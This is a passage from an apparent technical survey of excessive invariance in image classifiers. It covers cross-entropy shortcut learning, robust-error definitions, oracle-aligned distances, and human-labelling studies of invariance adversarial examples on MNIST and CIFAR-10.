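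Ordinary networks have the same weakness. ResNet-152 can't be run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues started from one image and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 gradient steps, with no limit on the size of the change, until its 1,000 logits nearly matched those of another image. Again, the resulting image showed one thing while its logits were close to those of an image of something else.

In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied CLIP and ImageBind, two large models whose internal representations (embeddings) many other systems use. They found that changes too small to notice could give an image nearly the same embedding as an unrelated one. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also reports high invariance in networks that process graphs.

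### Why cross-entropy permits this

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Their argument uses mutual information, $I(y;z)$, which measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. With ten equally common classes, a variable that fully determines the label provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. An invertible network preserves all the information in the image, so the chain rule of mutual information gives

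$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n)$$

where $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ is what the leftover variables add for someone who already knows the class variables.

Suppose that each digit in a training set appears on a background texture unique to its class. Shape and texture then each provide the full 3.32 bits of information about the label. If the class variables encode only texture, $I(y;z_s)$ is already at its maximum and $I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$ is zero, even though the leftover variables also determine the label. Cross-entropy rewards only an increase in $I(y;z_s)$, so it doesn't reward using shape as well. If the textures are later shuffled, the class variables no longer predict the label. The leftover variables still encode shape, but the classifier doesn't use them.

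This explains why a network can ignore a feature without penalty, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a reason why training would lead it to do so. For two classes, the loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is large and positive when the network is confidently right. The slope of this loss has magnitude 0.5 at $m = 0$ but only 0.0067 at $m = 5$. Once a network has learned one feature well enough to reach $m = 5$, an example provides about 1/75 as much signal for learning a second feature as it did at $m = 0$.

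The paper proves that, in a simplified network with two features that interact during training, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other. It lists excessive invariance as one consequence. It also notes that ignoring weaker features can reduce overfitting, as long as the dominant feature remains reliable.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a trained model may rely on a feature that is right 90% of the time even when another feature is always right. In their example, the input contains a perfect feature that equals the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples but was less than 40% accurate on test data in which the shortcut was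 usually wrong.

Gradient training with cross-entropy tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights that still separates all the training examples. A large shortcut needs only a small weight, and the classifier can use noise to fit the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that this classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is large enough, its exceptions are rare enough and there are enough noise coordinates. They propose losses that encourage equal confidence on all examples, and in this setting those losses lead the classifier to rely on the perfect feature.

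### Removing the label from the leftovers

The chain rule also suggests a remedy. If the leftover variables contained no information about the label, all of it would have to be in the class variables. Jacobsen and colleagues' independence cross-entropy loss adds a second classifier, with parameters $\phi$, that tries to predict the label from the leftovers:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\big]$$

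Here $p_\theta$ and $q_\phi$ are the probabilities that the network and the second classifier assign to the right label. The second classifier learns to find label information in the leftover variables, while the network learns to remove that information and still answer correctly. Another term pushes the leftover variables towards independent normal distributions, which makes training more stable.

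Their theorem concerns images that an attacker has altered, written here with a prime. It makes three assumptions:

- Training has succeeded completely, so $I(y;z_n) = 0$.
- The alteration does not make the leftover variables more informative about the label.
- The leftovers do not make the class variables more informative, so $I'(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I'(y;z_s)$. This rules out codes in which each part is meaningless without the other.

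The proof takes one line:

$$I'(y;x) = I'(y;z_n) + I'(y;z_s \mid z_n) \;\le\; 0 + I'(y;z_s) \;\le\; I'(y;x)$$

The last step holds because the class variables are computed from the image, so they can't contain more information about the label than the image does. Therefore $I'(y;z_s) = I'(y;x)$, and the class variables keep all the label information that remains in the altered images.

The theorem's three assumptions don't establish its stronger published conclusion, that the class variables keep all the information in the original images. An attacker who turned every image grey would satisfy all three assumptions but leave no information. Keeping the information also doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a network that always swapped threes and fives would have class variables as informative as those of a perfect network.

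On MNIST, the new loss left test error almost unchanged (0.38%, compared with 0.39%). Swapping in another digit's leftover variables now changed only the digit's style, as intended. But a classifier trained on the leftover variables had an error of 27.7%, compared with about 90% for guessing. Fano's inequality implies that these variables must still have contained at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit, so the theorem's first assumption did not hold.

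For a harder test, Jacobsen and colleagues added a cue to the training digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the image revealed the class, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture, and they shuffled the textures in the test images.

| Network and loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, textures shuffled |
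|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

All three networks made almost no errors while the cue was present. The paper reports improvements of up to 38 points, but that figure compares the last row with the ResNet. In the same invertible network, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. An error of 35% is still very high for digits that remain legible, and these experiments used nothing more complex than MNIST.

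### Modelling the whole image

Another approach is to train a model to predict the image from the label. To classify an image, this generative classifier computes how probable the image is under each label and picks the label that gives the highest probability. It can't rely on a single cue, because it has to account for everything in the image.

Early results were discouraging. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained invertible networks this way and tried to reject attacked images as improbable. One of their attacks always fooled the classifier and passed this check on CIFAR-10, but never did both on MNIST. Part of the problem is that describing a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000 bits, and the label accounts for at most 3.32 of them. A model can therefore describe images very well while capturing almost nothing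 about their classes.

Newer generative models do better, at least against shortcuts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The classifier adds noise to an image and chooses the label that best helps the model remove it. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, its accuracy on the worst group of images was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training.

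The generative approach also beat ordinary training and three other remedies on four further benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. On the only text benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. During training on that benchmark, the learning signal from typical examples quickly vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one, as the gradient-starvation account would predict. Li and colleagues say these classifiers take an impractical amount of computation to run, because they have to evaluate every possible label. The benchmarks test for shortcuts, not for metamers.

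### Are unlimited changes too easy?

In the ResNet-152 attack, the researchers start with image B and alter it until the network's output matches its output for image A. The result is an invariance adversarial example relative to A, because the content differs but the output is the same, and an ordinary sensitivity adversarial example relative to B. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that without a limit on the change, the same image can be both kinds, depending on which image it is compared with. One could therefore object that metamers are just ordinary adversarial examples under a new name.

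*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that moves from a source image, such as a goose, towards a target image, such as a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then makes a small correction to keep that confidence high. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by only about 2/255 in a typical pixel value.

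As the source image was gradually blended into the final image, the network's confidence in the source class averaged 96%. When a standard attack was used to make the network classify a terrier as a goose, confidence in "goose" fell to nearly zero partway along the same kind of path. A terrier that the network calls a goose can therefore lie in the same large region as the real goose, rather than being an isolated error.

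Tramèr and colleagues consider only the network's final answer. The attack would be trivial if changes were unlimited, so their definition counts an image only if it lies within the perturbation radius of the original. This limit excludes most of the metamers described above, but it makes the remaining failures directly relevant to robust training.

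## How can a robustness requirement make a network ignore real changes?

Suppose every input is a single number and the right label is its sign. The data contain only +1 and −3, equally often, and we require robustness at a radius of 1.5. A classifier must then label everything from −0.5 to 2.5 as positive and everything from −4.5 to −1.5 as negative.

A classifier that switches at −1 meets this requirement, with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy, but it misclassifies every number between −1 and 0. The classifier that switches at 0 is right about every number, yet its robust accuracy is only 50%. An attacker can move +1 to −0.25, and the formula for robust error counts the classifier's correct answer, "negative", as a mistake because the original label was "positive".

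Any threshold between −1.5 and −0.5 has perfect robust accuracy here, but each one misclassifies some inputs. As the radius grows towards 2, the range of acceptable thresholds shrinks towards −1, the midpoint between the two data values. The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues would also switch there, so their proof that separated classes allow perfect robust accuracy doesn't guarantee correct answers between the classes. At a radius of 0.9, any threshold from −2.1 to 0.1 is acceptable, so the robustness requirement no longer penalizes the correct classifier, but it doesn't favor it over the others in that range.

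### Two definitions of robust error

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two definitions of robust error. The usual one, which they call "constant in the ball", compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original input. The other, "exact in the ball", compares it with the right label of the changed input:

$$R^E_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)\neq O(x+\delta)\text{ for some }\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big]$$

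In the example, the two definitions rank the classifiers in opposite orders:

| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball error | Exact-in-the-ball error |
|---|---|---|
| Switches at −1 | 0% | 50% |
| Switches at 0 (correct) | 50% | 0% |

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact definition, although it requires the right label for inputs outside the dataset.

The constant definition, which requires a classifier to give every input within the radius the original input's label, can favour a useless classifier even at the smallest possible radius. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the label is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes the right label, so the correct rule has a robust error of 100% at a radius of one bit. If both labels are equally common, a classifier that always answers "even" has a robust error of only 50%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning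 against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that a constant function can be the best classifier by this measure at a radius of one bit, and always is once the radius is large enough to cover the whole input space.

### When the norm and the oracle disagree

Tramèr and colleagues give a general account of the problem. They define the label-changing distance of an input $x$ with label $y$ as the size of the smallest change that makes the oracle give it another class:

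$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\lVert\delta\rVert : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}$$

In the one-dimensional example, this distance is 1 for the input +1 and 3 for the input −3, so the radius of 1.5 is too large for +1.

One might hope to avoid the problem with a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to anything outside that class:

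$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever } O(x)=O(x_1)\text{ and }O(x_2)\neq O(x)$$

Ordinary distance on the number line fails this test, since +1 is closer to −0.5 than to +5.

Now take an image $x$ for which a norm is misaligned. Let $x_2$ be the closest image of another class, at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and let $x_1$ be an image of the same class as $x$ that lies further away. There are two cases:

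- If the radius is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, then $x_1$ lies outside the ball. The classifier can meet the requirement and still mislabel $x_1$, which is a sensitivity error.
- If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, then $x_2$ lies inside the ball. A classifier that meets the requirement must give $x_2$ the label of $x$, which is an invariance error.

A radius large enough to cover $x_1$ also covers $x_2$, so no single radius rules out both errors. However, the first error is only possible, while the second is certain. A classifier that agreed with the oracle everywhere would meet the requirement at any radius below the label-changing distance. The argument therefore shows a limit of the requirement but doesn't prove that every classifier must make one of the two errors.

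Photographs provide clear examples of misalignment. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the tennis ball in an ImageNet picture with a strawberry, a change of l-2 length 23.2. They also altered the original picture with a nearly invisible perturbation of length 24.3. Any l-2 ball around the original that includes the perturbed picture also includes the strawberry picture. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple by a change of length 19, while random noise of the same length left the goldfinch easy to recognize.

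These changes are much larger than those in the usual tests. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the largest change allowed by the standard ImageNet radius of 4/255 has an l-2 length of about 6. The examples show that l-2 distance is a poor guide to what an image depicts, but not that the standard radii are too large.

### A perfect distance would already solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself. Suppose we had such a distance for CIFAR-10. We could then pick one labelled photograph of each class, $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$, and give any new image the label of the nearest one:

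$$f(x) = \arg\min_i\,\mathrm{dist}(x,a_i)$$

If $x$ shows a cat, alignment means that $x$ is closer to the cat photograph than to any of the other nine photographs. The same holds for every class, so ten labelled examples, one per class, would be enough to classify every image correctly.

Conversely, we can use a perfect classifier to define a distance that is aligned with the oracle. The distance between two images is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

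The definition of alignment is very strict, though. If someone gradually changes a picture of a cat until people no longer call it a cat, the last image that still counts as a cat is extremely close in any norm to the first that doesn't, and much further from most other cats. Every norm is therefore misaligned near the edge of a class. The lemma rules out a perfect distance as a shortcut, but an imperfect distance could still match human judgment much better than the l-2 norm does.

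Existing alternatives to the usual norms also fail to match human perception. The behavioural study *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared people's judgments of small changes with the whole family of pixel norms, which includes l-0, l-2 and l-infinity, and with earth mover's distance, structural similarity and distance between a network's internal representations. None of these measures fitted people's judgments. The best approximation was the pixel 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed pixel changes.

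Attacks can also distort the distances that neural networks learn. *LipSim* (2023) tested DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look. An attack with an l-2 radius of 1.0 raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6. That is a large distance on this scale, although such tiny perturbations leave images looking the same to people.

### Features that are too robust

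If a radius is larger than the label-changing distance, one might expect training to fail, or at least test accuracy to suffer. Tramèr and colleagues explain why neither need happen, using a variation on the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. A hidden class $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has three kinds of feature:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2} \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\tfrac{1}{k})\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\Big)$$

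The oracle uses only the sign of $x_1$. The number $k$ controls how closely the other features follow the class. In the world at large, $k$ is high. With $k=100$, for example, the second feature matches the class only 50.5% of the time.

Datasets are tidier than the world, because the people who make them leave out unusual examples. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by setting $k = 1+\alpha$ for a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the second feature matches the class with probability

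$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1.1}\Big) \approx 95.5\%$$

This makes $x_2$ an overly robust feature. It predicts the label in the dataset, and reversing its sign takes a change of at least 1, but a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ and therefore the correct label. The table compares classifiers that use one feature each. It leaves out the small share of labelling mistakes that the model includes.

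| l-infinity radius and measure | Sign of $x_1$ (the oracle's rule) | Sign of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.49 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Agreement with the oracle under the worst change up to 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

Robust training would favour the correct feature at a radius of 0.49, but $x_2$ at 0.99. The classifier trained at 0.99 would perform very well on any test set from the same source. Yet an attacker could make it disagree with the oracle on every input by moving $x_1$ across zero wherever the classifier was originally right.

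Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier on this dataset is vulnerable to tiny perturbations of the weak features $x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}$. This doesn't follow from the model they define. The labelling mistakes are independent of the features, so once we know $x_1$, the other features add no information about the label. The sign of $x_1$ is therefore the most accurate rule, and it withstands any change below 0.5. The result about $x_2$ doesn't depend on this claim.

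Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image as a real example of an overly robust feature. This number is probably not very useful for recognizing handwritten eights in general, but in MNIST it predicts them fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Such features must exist in MNIST, because one network has a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4, and changes within that radius often make people see a different digit.

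### Earlier constructions

Jacobsen and colleagues had already described a simple MNIST classifier with the same fault. Like some of the networks Schmidt and colleagues tested, it first turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. On MNIST, pixel changes smaller than 0.5 therefore rarely affect what the rest of the network receives.

An attacker can take a white "1" on a black background, darken its strokes to 0.51, and add the missing strokes of a "4" at 0.49. No pixel changes by more than 0.5, but people now see a grey "4". The thresholding step restores the original "1" exactly, so the network still classifies the image as a "1" with the same confidence.

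Jacobsen and colleagues also use a linear map to show that sensitivity and invariance are separate properties. The largest and smallest singular values of the map's matrix are the most and the least that an input change of length 1 can move the output. If these values are 1 and 0.01, a change in one direction moves the output a hundred times as far as an equal change in another. Limiting the largest value makes the map less sensitive but doesn't keep the smallest above zero, and scaling the whole map down lowers both.

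The two-sphere classifier, which ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, is both too invariant and too sensitive. An attacker can move an inner point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer. An attacker can also shift some of an outer point's length into the ignored coordinates, which makes the classifier answer "inner" even though the point is still on the outer sphere. The first attack works only on inner points and the second only on outer points, so a test that used only one kind of attack would miss one of the two flaws.

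### Why test accuracy hides the fault

A test set usually comes from the same process as the training set, so it has the same gaps. The one-dimensional data contain no numbers between −1 and 0, the only range where the flawed classifier is wrong. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their invariance adversarial examples.

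Measuring robust accuracy doesn't reveal whether a network ignores real changes, because it compares the network's answer for every perturbed image with the original label. Stronger attacks and certificates have the same limitation. A certificate guarantees that the network gives the same answer for every image within some radius of the original. If that radius is larger than the smallest change that alters the true label, the network must be wrong about some image within it, because those images don't all have the same true label.

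Gourdeau and colleagues prove that for some tasks no amount of ordinary data is enough to identify the right rule. Suppose the first two bits of every input in the data are equal. The label might be the first bit or the second, and both rules fit every example. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, so any classifier is wrong on the changed input under at least one of them. A classifier can therefore have zero standard error under both rules, but its exact-in-the-ball errors at a radius of one bit add up to at least 100%, so the error under one of the rules is at least 50%.

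A network can also become too invariant when the changes it sees in training never alter the right answer. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, studied networks that find minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a graph. An algorithm can compute the right answer without human judgment. Attaching extra material to a graph by a single link never changes which of the original links belong to the tree, but attaching it by two links can.

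Dong and Qin trained a transformer to ignore attachments with one link. On graphs of the size used in training, its accuracy hardly changed, and one-link attachments altered its answer on 0.52% to 2.02% of graphs, depending on the training method, down from 2.91%. But it also responded less often to two-link attachments that changed the right answer, in 66.0% to 79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%.

A different check changed the answer by lowering the weight of one of the original links. The network's response rate on this check was about 99.5% both before and after the extra invariance was added, so an evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the invariance did no harm. The task doesn't force this trade-off. When Dong and Qin split the graph wherever a single link or point joined two parts, and ran the ordinarily trained network on each part separately, one-link attachments no longer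 changed any answers, and the network still responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments.

### A few training images are enough

Robust training alters every training image, but altering far fewer can also make a network locally invariant. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) started with a CIFAR-10 network that had 90% test accuracy. They randomly chose 100 of its 50,000 training images and altered each just enough to change the network's prediction. They then continued training with the altered images in place of the originals, keeping the original labels.

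Test accuracy stayed at 90%, but the decision boundary had moved much further away from the 100 altered images in the direction of the original perturbation. It had changed far less around 1,000 unaltered training images.

An artificial dataset shows how abruptly this can happen. One feature is $+\varepsilon$ for one class and $-\varepsilon$ for the other. A second feature takes values that alternate between the classes every 10 units, and 98 further directions contain only noise. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the trained network nearly ignored the first feature and learned the alternating pattern. When $\varepsilon$ was above 0.5, it used only the first feature. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit therefore made the network ignore a pattern with 10-unit spacing, although test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

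Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similar effect in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The perturbations consisted almost entirely of coarse patterns, but the network's tolerance grew most for changes in fine detail. They conclude that small perturbations of the training images make the network insensitive to some features, including features that the perturbations barely change.

A network can also stop responding to a feature because its training data no longer require it. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, trained a network on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only coarse patterns and one with only fine detail. The network reached 57.29% accuracy on the fine-detail images. After 30 more passes through the coarse images alone, that figure fell to 10.01%, no better than guessing, even though being able to use fine detail had not reduced its accuracy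 on the coarse images.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call the effect of the 100 altered images excessive invariance, but they measured only the distance to the network's decision boundary. They did not ask people whether the right label changed before the network's answer did, so some of the added invariance may have been harmless.

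## What happened when robust networks were checked against human labels?

To test whether robust networks ignore real changes, researchers need altered images and people to label them. Tramèr and colleagues did this with MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii. Pixel distances are also more meaningful for centred digits than for photographs.

### Turning one digit into another

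The attack doesn't use the network under test. It looks for a small change that makes people see a different digit, so the researchers could test every network on the same images and collect human labels only once. Starting from a test digit, such as an 8, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the training digits of other classes.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels (the images are 28 pixels wide), shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%.
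3. Keep the version that is closest to the 8.

A slightly rotated 3 is still a 3, so the search might find a 3 that lies almost exactly on top of the 8. The next step depends on the norm.

For l-0, the algorithm marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 between the two images and groups them into clusters. It then tries every combination of clusters and uses a generative network to identify which results look like real digits. In the paper's example, changing one of three clusters was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. The method halved the size of the change on average, and successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

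For l-infinity, the algorithm moves each pixel of the original $x$ towards the aligned digit $t$ as far as the radius allows:

$$x^* = x + \mathrm{clip}(t - x,\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon)$$

The clip function limits each pixel's change to at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The researchers also picked target classes that gave convincing results, so a 1 always became a 7 or a 4.

At a radius of 0.3, a white stroke that should disappear only fades to 0.7, while a new stroke on the black background reaches 0.3, so the old digit is still much brighter than the new one. At 0.4, the two values are 0.6 and 0.4, which probably explains why the larger radius worked so much better.

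One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

### How often people changed their label

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Images | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
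| Unaltered | 0% |
| l-0, automated | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l-infinity 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, handmade | 88% |

All the human labelers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. At a radius of 0.4, a person with an image editor changed the label people gave a digit more than twice as often as the algorithm did, so the automated figures underestimate how many digits can be changed this way within that radius.

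Some of the automated figures seem to follow a looser rule than 70% agreement. For the l-0 attack, the paper counts 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107 images out of 100. In an earlier version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues reported 48 new labels under the 70% rule, which makes the total 100. They also reported 14 relabelled images at a radius of 0.3, although their table already showed 21%. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common label changed.

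### Ordinary and robust networks compared

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the automatically generated images that people had relabelled. The table shows how often each network gave the new human label. It omits results for changes that a defence was not designed to withstand, such as l-0 changes for a network trained against l-infinity ones.

| Network | l-0 | l-infinity 0.3 | l-infinity 0.4 |
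|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at l-infinity 0.3 | – | 0% | – |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| l-0 sparse | 38% | – | – |

ABS ("analysis by synthesis") has a generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. The l-0 sparse network uses a Fourier transform to remove changes that affect only a few pixels. All five networks gave the same label as people did on 99% of unaltered digits.

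Every robust network matched the human labels less often than the ordinary network did. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at a radius of 0.4 by the usual measure, but it gave the human label for only 8% of the relabelled images at that radius. The ordinary network did better at 0.4 than at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a larger change is more likely to alter a network's answer, so a relabelled image with a smaller change is a harder test.

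These percentages come from few images. They match counts out of 55, 21 and 37 images, so the ordinary network's 33% is 7 images out of 21. The difference between 7 correct and 0 correct is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 7 and ABS's 3 could be.

The comparison also depends on which ordinary network is used. The one in the earlier version of the study matched the human labels on 54% of the l-0 images and none of the l-infinity images at 0.3. Compared with that network, ABS would have looked slightly better on the l-0 images, and adversarial training would have made no difference at 0.3.

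Tramèr and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training networks of the same design at l-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. They found that agreement with human labels fell as the training radius grew, and that even radii below 0.1 reduced it.

The added invariance also extended to larger perturbations than the robustness did. A network trained at a radius of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of 6% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, yet at both of those radii its labels matched human labels on relabelled images less often than the ordinary network's did. One possible reason is that PGD needs to find only one direction that changes the network's prediction, while the algorithm that blends digits sets its direction without using the network.

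Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

### A valid certificate with a false premise

The most striking result concerns the MNIST network that another group had trained, which has a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4.

On the 100 automated images at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the certificate would suggest, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched the human labels 12% of the time.

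A network that always returned the original label would do equally well. It would score 63% on the automated images and 12% on the handmade ones, because those are the shares for which people kept the original label.

The proof is correct, but going from a constant answer to "87% robust accuracy" assumes that the right answer doesn't change either. Human labels show that this assumption fails for most of the handmade images. Gourdeau and colleagues' exact-in-the-ball definition compares each answer with the right label of the altered image. Under that definition, the network's robust accuracy on those 50 digits is at most 12%.

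That figure describes the worst case near each digit. The handmade images were designed to change the label, so it is weak evidence of how the network would do on ordinary handwritten digits.

### Separated classes can still be too close

The distances that Yang and colleagues measured do not rule this problem out. The two closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in l-infinity distance, which is more than twice 0.3, so some classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training set at a radius of 0.3. But people relabelled 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones at that radius.

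The two results are compatible because separation measures only the distance between digits in the dataset, and the nearest image that people would put in another class may not be in the dataset. For example, a faint 4 drawn over a fading 1 is unlike the digits in MNIST, but people can read it as a 4.

Separation does set an upper limit on the radius. Suppose that every image within $\varepsilon$ of a training digit keeps that digit's label. The balls around two digits of different classes then can't share an image, because that image would need two labels. The digits must therefore be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, which gives

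$$\varepsilon < \frac{0.737}{2} \approx 0.37$$

A radius of 0.4 fails the separation test, so it can't preserve every label. No classifier can have perfect robust accuracy on the training set at that radius, although one can come close if few pairs of digits are that near to each other. A radius of 0.3 passes the test, but some perturbations within it still change the label, so only human judgments can show that a radius is small enough.

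Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST. Nobody in the study labelled images altered that little, so the human labels don't show that 0.1 is too large.

### Small samples and simple digits

The shares in the first table are based on only 100 automated or 50 handmade images, so they have margins of error of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. If the same 40 people labelled all the altered images, each image received only about five or six labels on average. The difference between 0% for unaltered digits and 88% for handmade ones is far too large to be explained by these limitations, but the comparisons between networks are much less certain.

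A later experiment supports the main comparison. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested networks of a single design on the handmade digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published. Agreement with the human labels was 80.0% after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to 88.9%. These scores cover all the handmade images, including those that people had not relabelled, so they aren't comparable with the earlier table. The experiment reused the original human labels and therefore doesn't check them.

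Rauter and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They generated 500 images with the automated attack and asked ten people to label them, because the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. Training an ordinary network on the algorithm's labels reduced its standard accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%. Training on both ordinary adversarial examples and the 500 human-labelled images gave 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement with people. On both measures, this network fell between the two original ones, with less robustness than the adversarially trained network and less agreement with people than the ordinary one.

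MNIST is unusual because its digits are nearly black and white, which lets networks withstand changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel. The usual CIFAR-10 radius is only 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem on photographs once networks become robust at larger radii. They cite a 2018 study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images, but those changes were about three times the usual radius.

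### Attacked photographs at the usual radius

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network mislabelled about 630 of these even without an attack.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, rated their confidence in each label as low or high, and then labelled the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, roughly 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images and was right 44% of the time.

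The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They classed 39% of the invalid images (about 280) as deceptive, meaning that most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. The attack had often added visible features of another animal, such as a bird or a deer, to these images. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

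Removing the invalid images changes the scores:

| Test images | Network | Estimated average human |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 that remain | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The human scores depend on the untested assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the ceiling of about 90% that the same researchers predicted for ever-larger networks. The similarity might be a coincidence, since the attack targeted the network, not the people.

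Three judges from the research team are a weak substitute for the oracle. They knew what the study was about, although they also knew the CIFAR-10 classes well. The validity rule doesn't depend on whether the judges recognized the unaltered photograph, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear from the start. On the other hand, a lucky guess could make an invalid image count as valid. The researchers put some of the images in a public quiz so that other people could add their judgments.

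The deceptive images show a different problem from the MNIST examples. The network and people changed their answers in the same way, so the network was arguably right, but the benchmark still counted its answer as an error.

Invariance errors would be among the 7,371 images on which the network kept its answer. If an attack had made one of those look like another animal, the benchmark would have counted the network's unchanged answer as a success. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't show these images to people, so their study doesn't measure how often this happens. The corrected score of 79.49% may therefore be too high, because it excludes invalid images that the network got wrong but still counts any among the 7,371 as correct.

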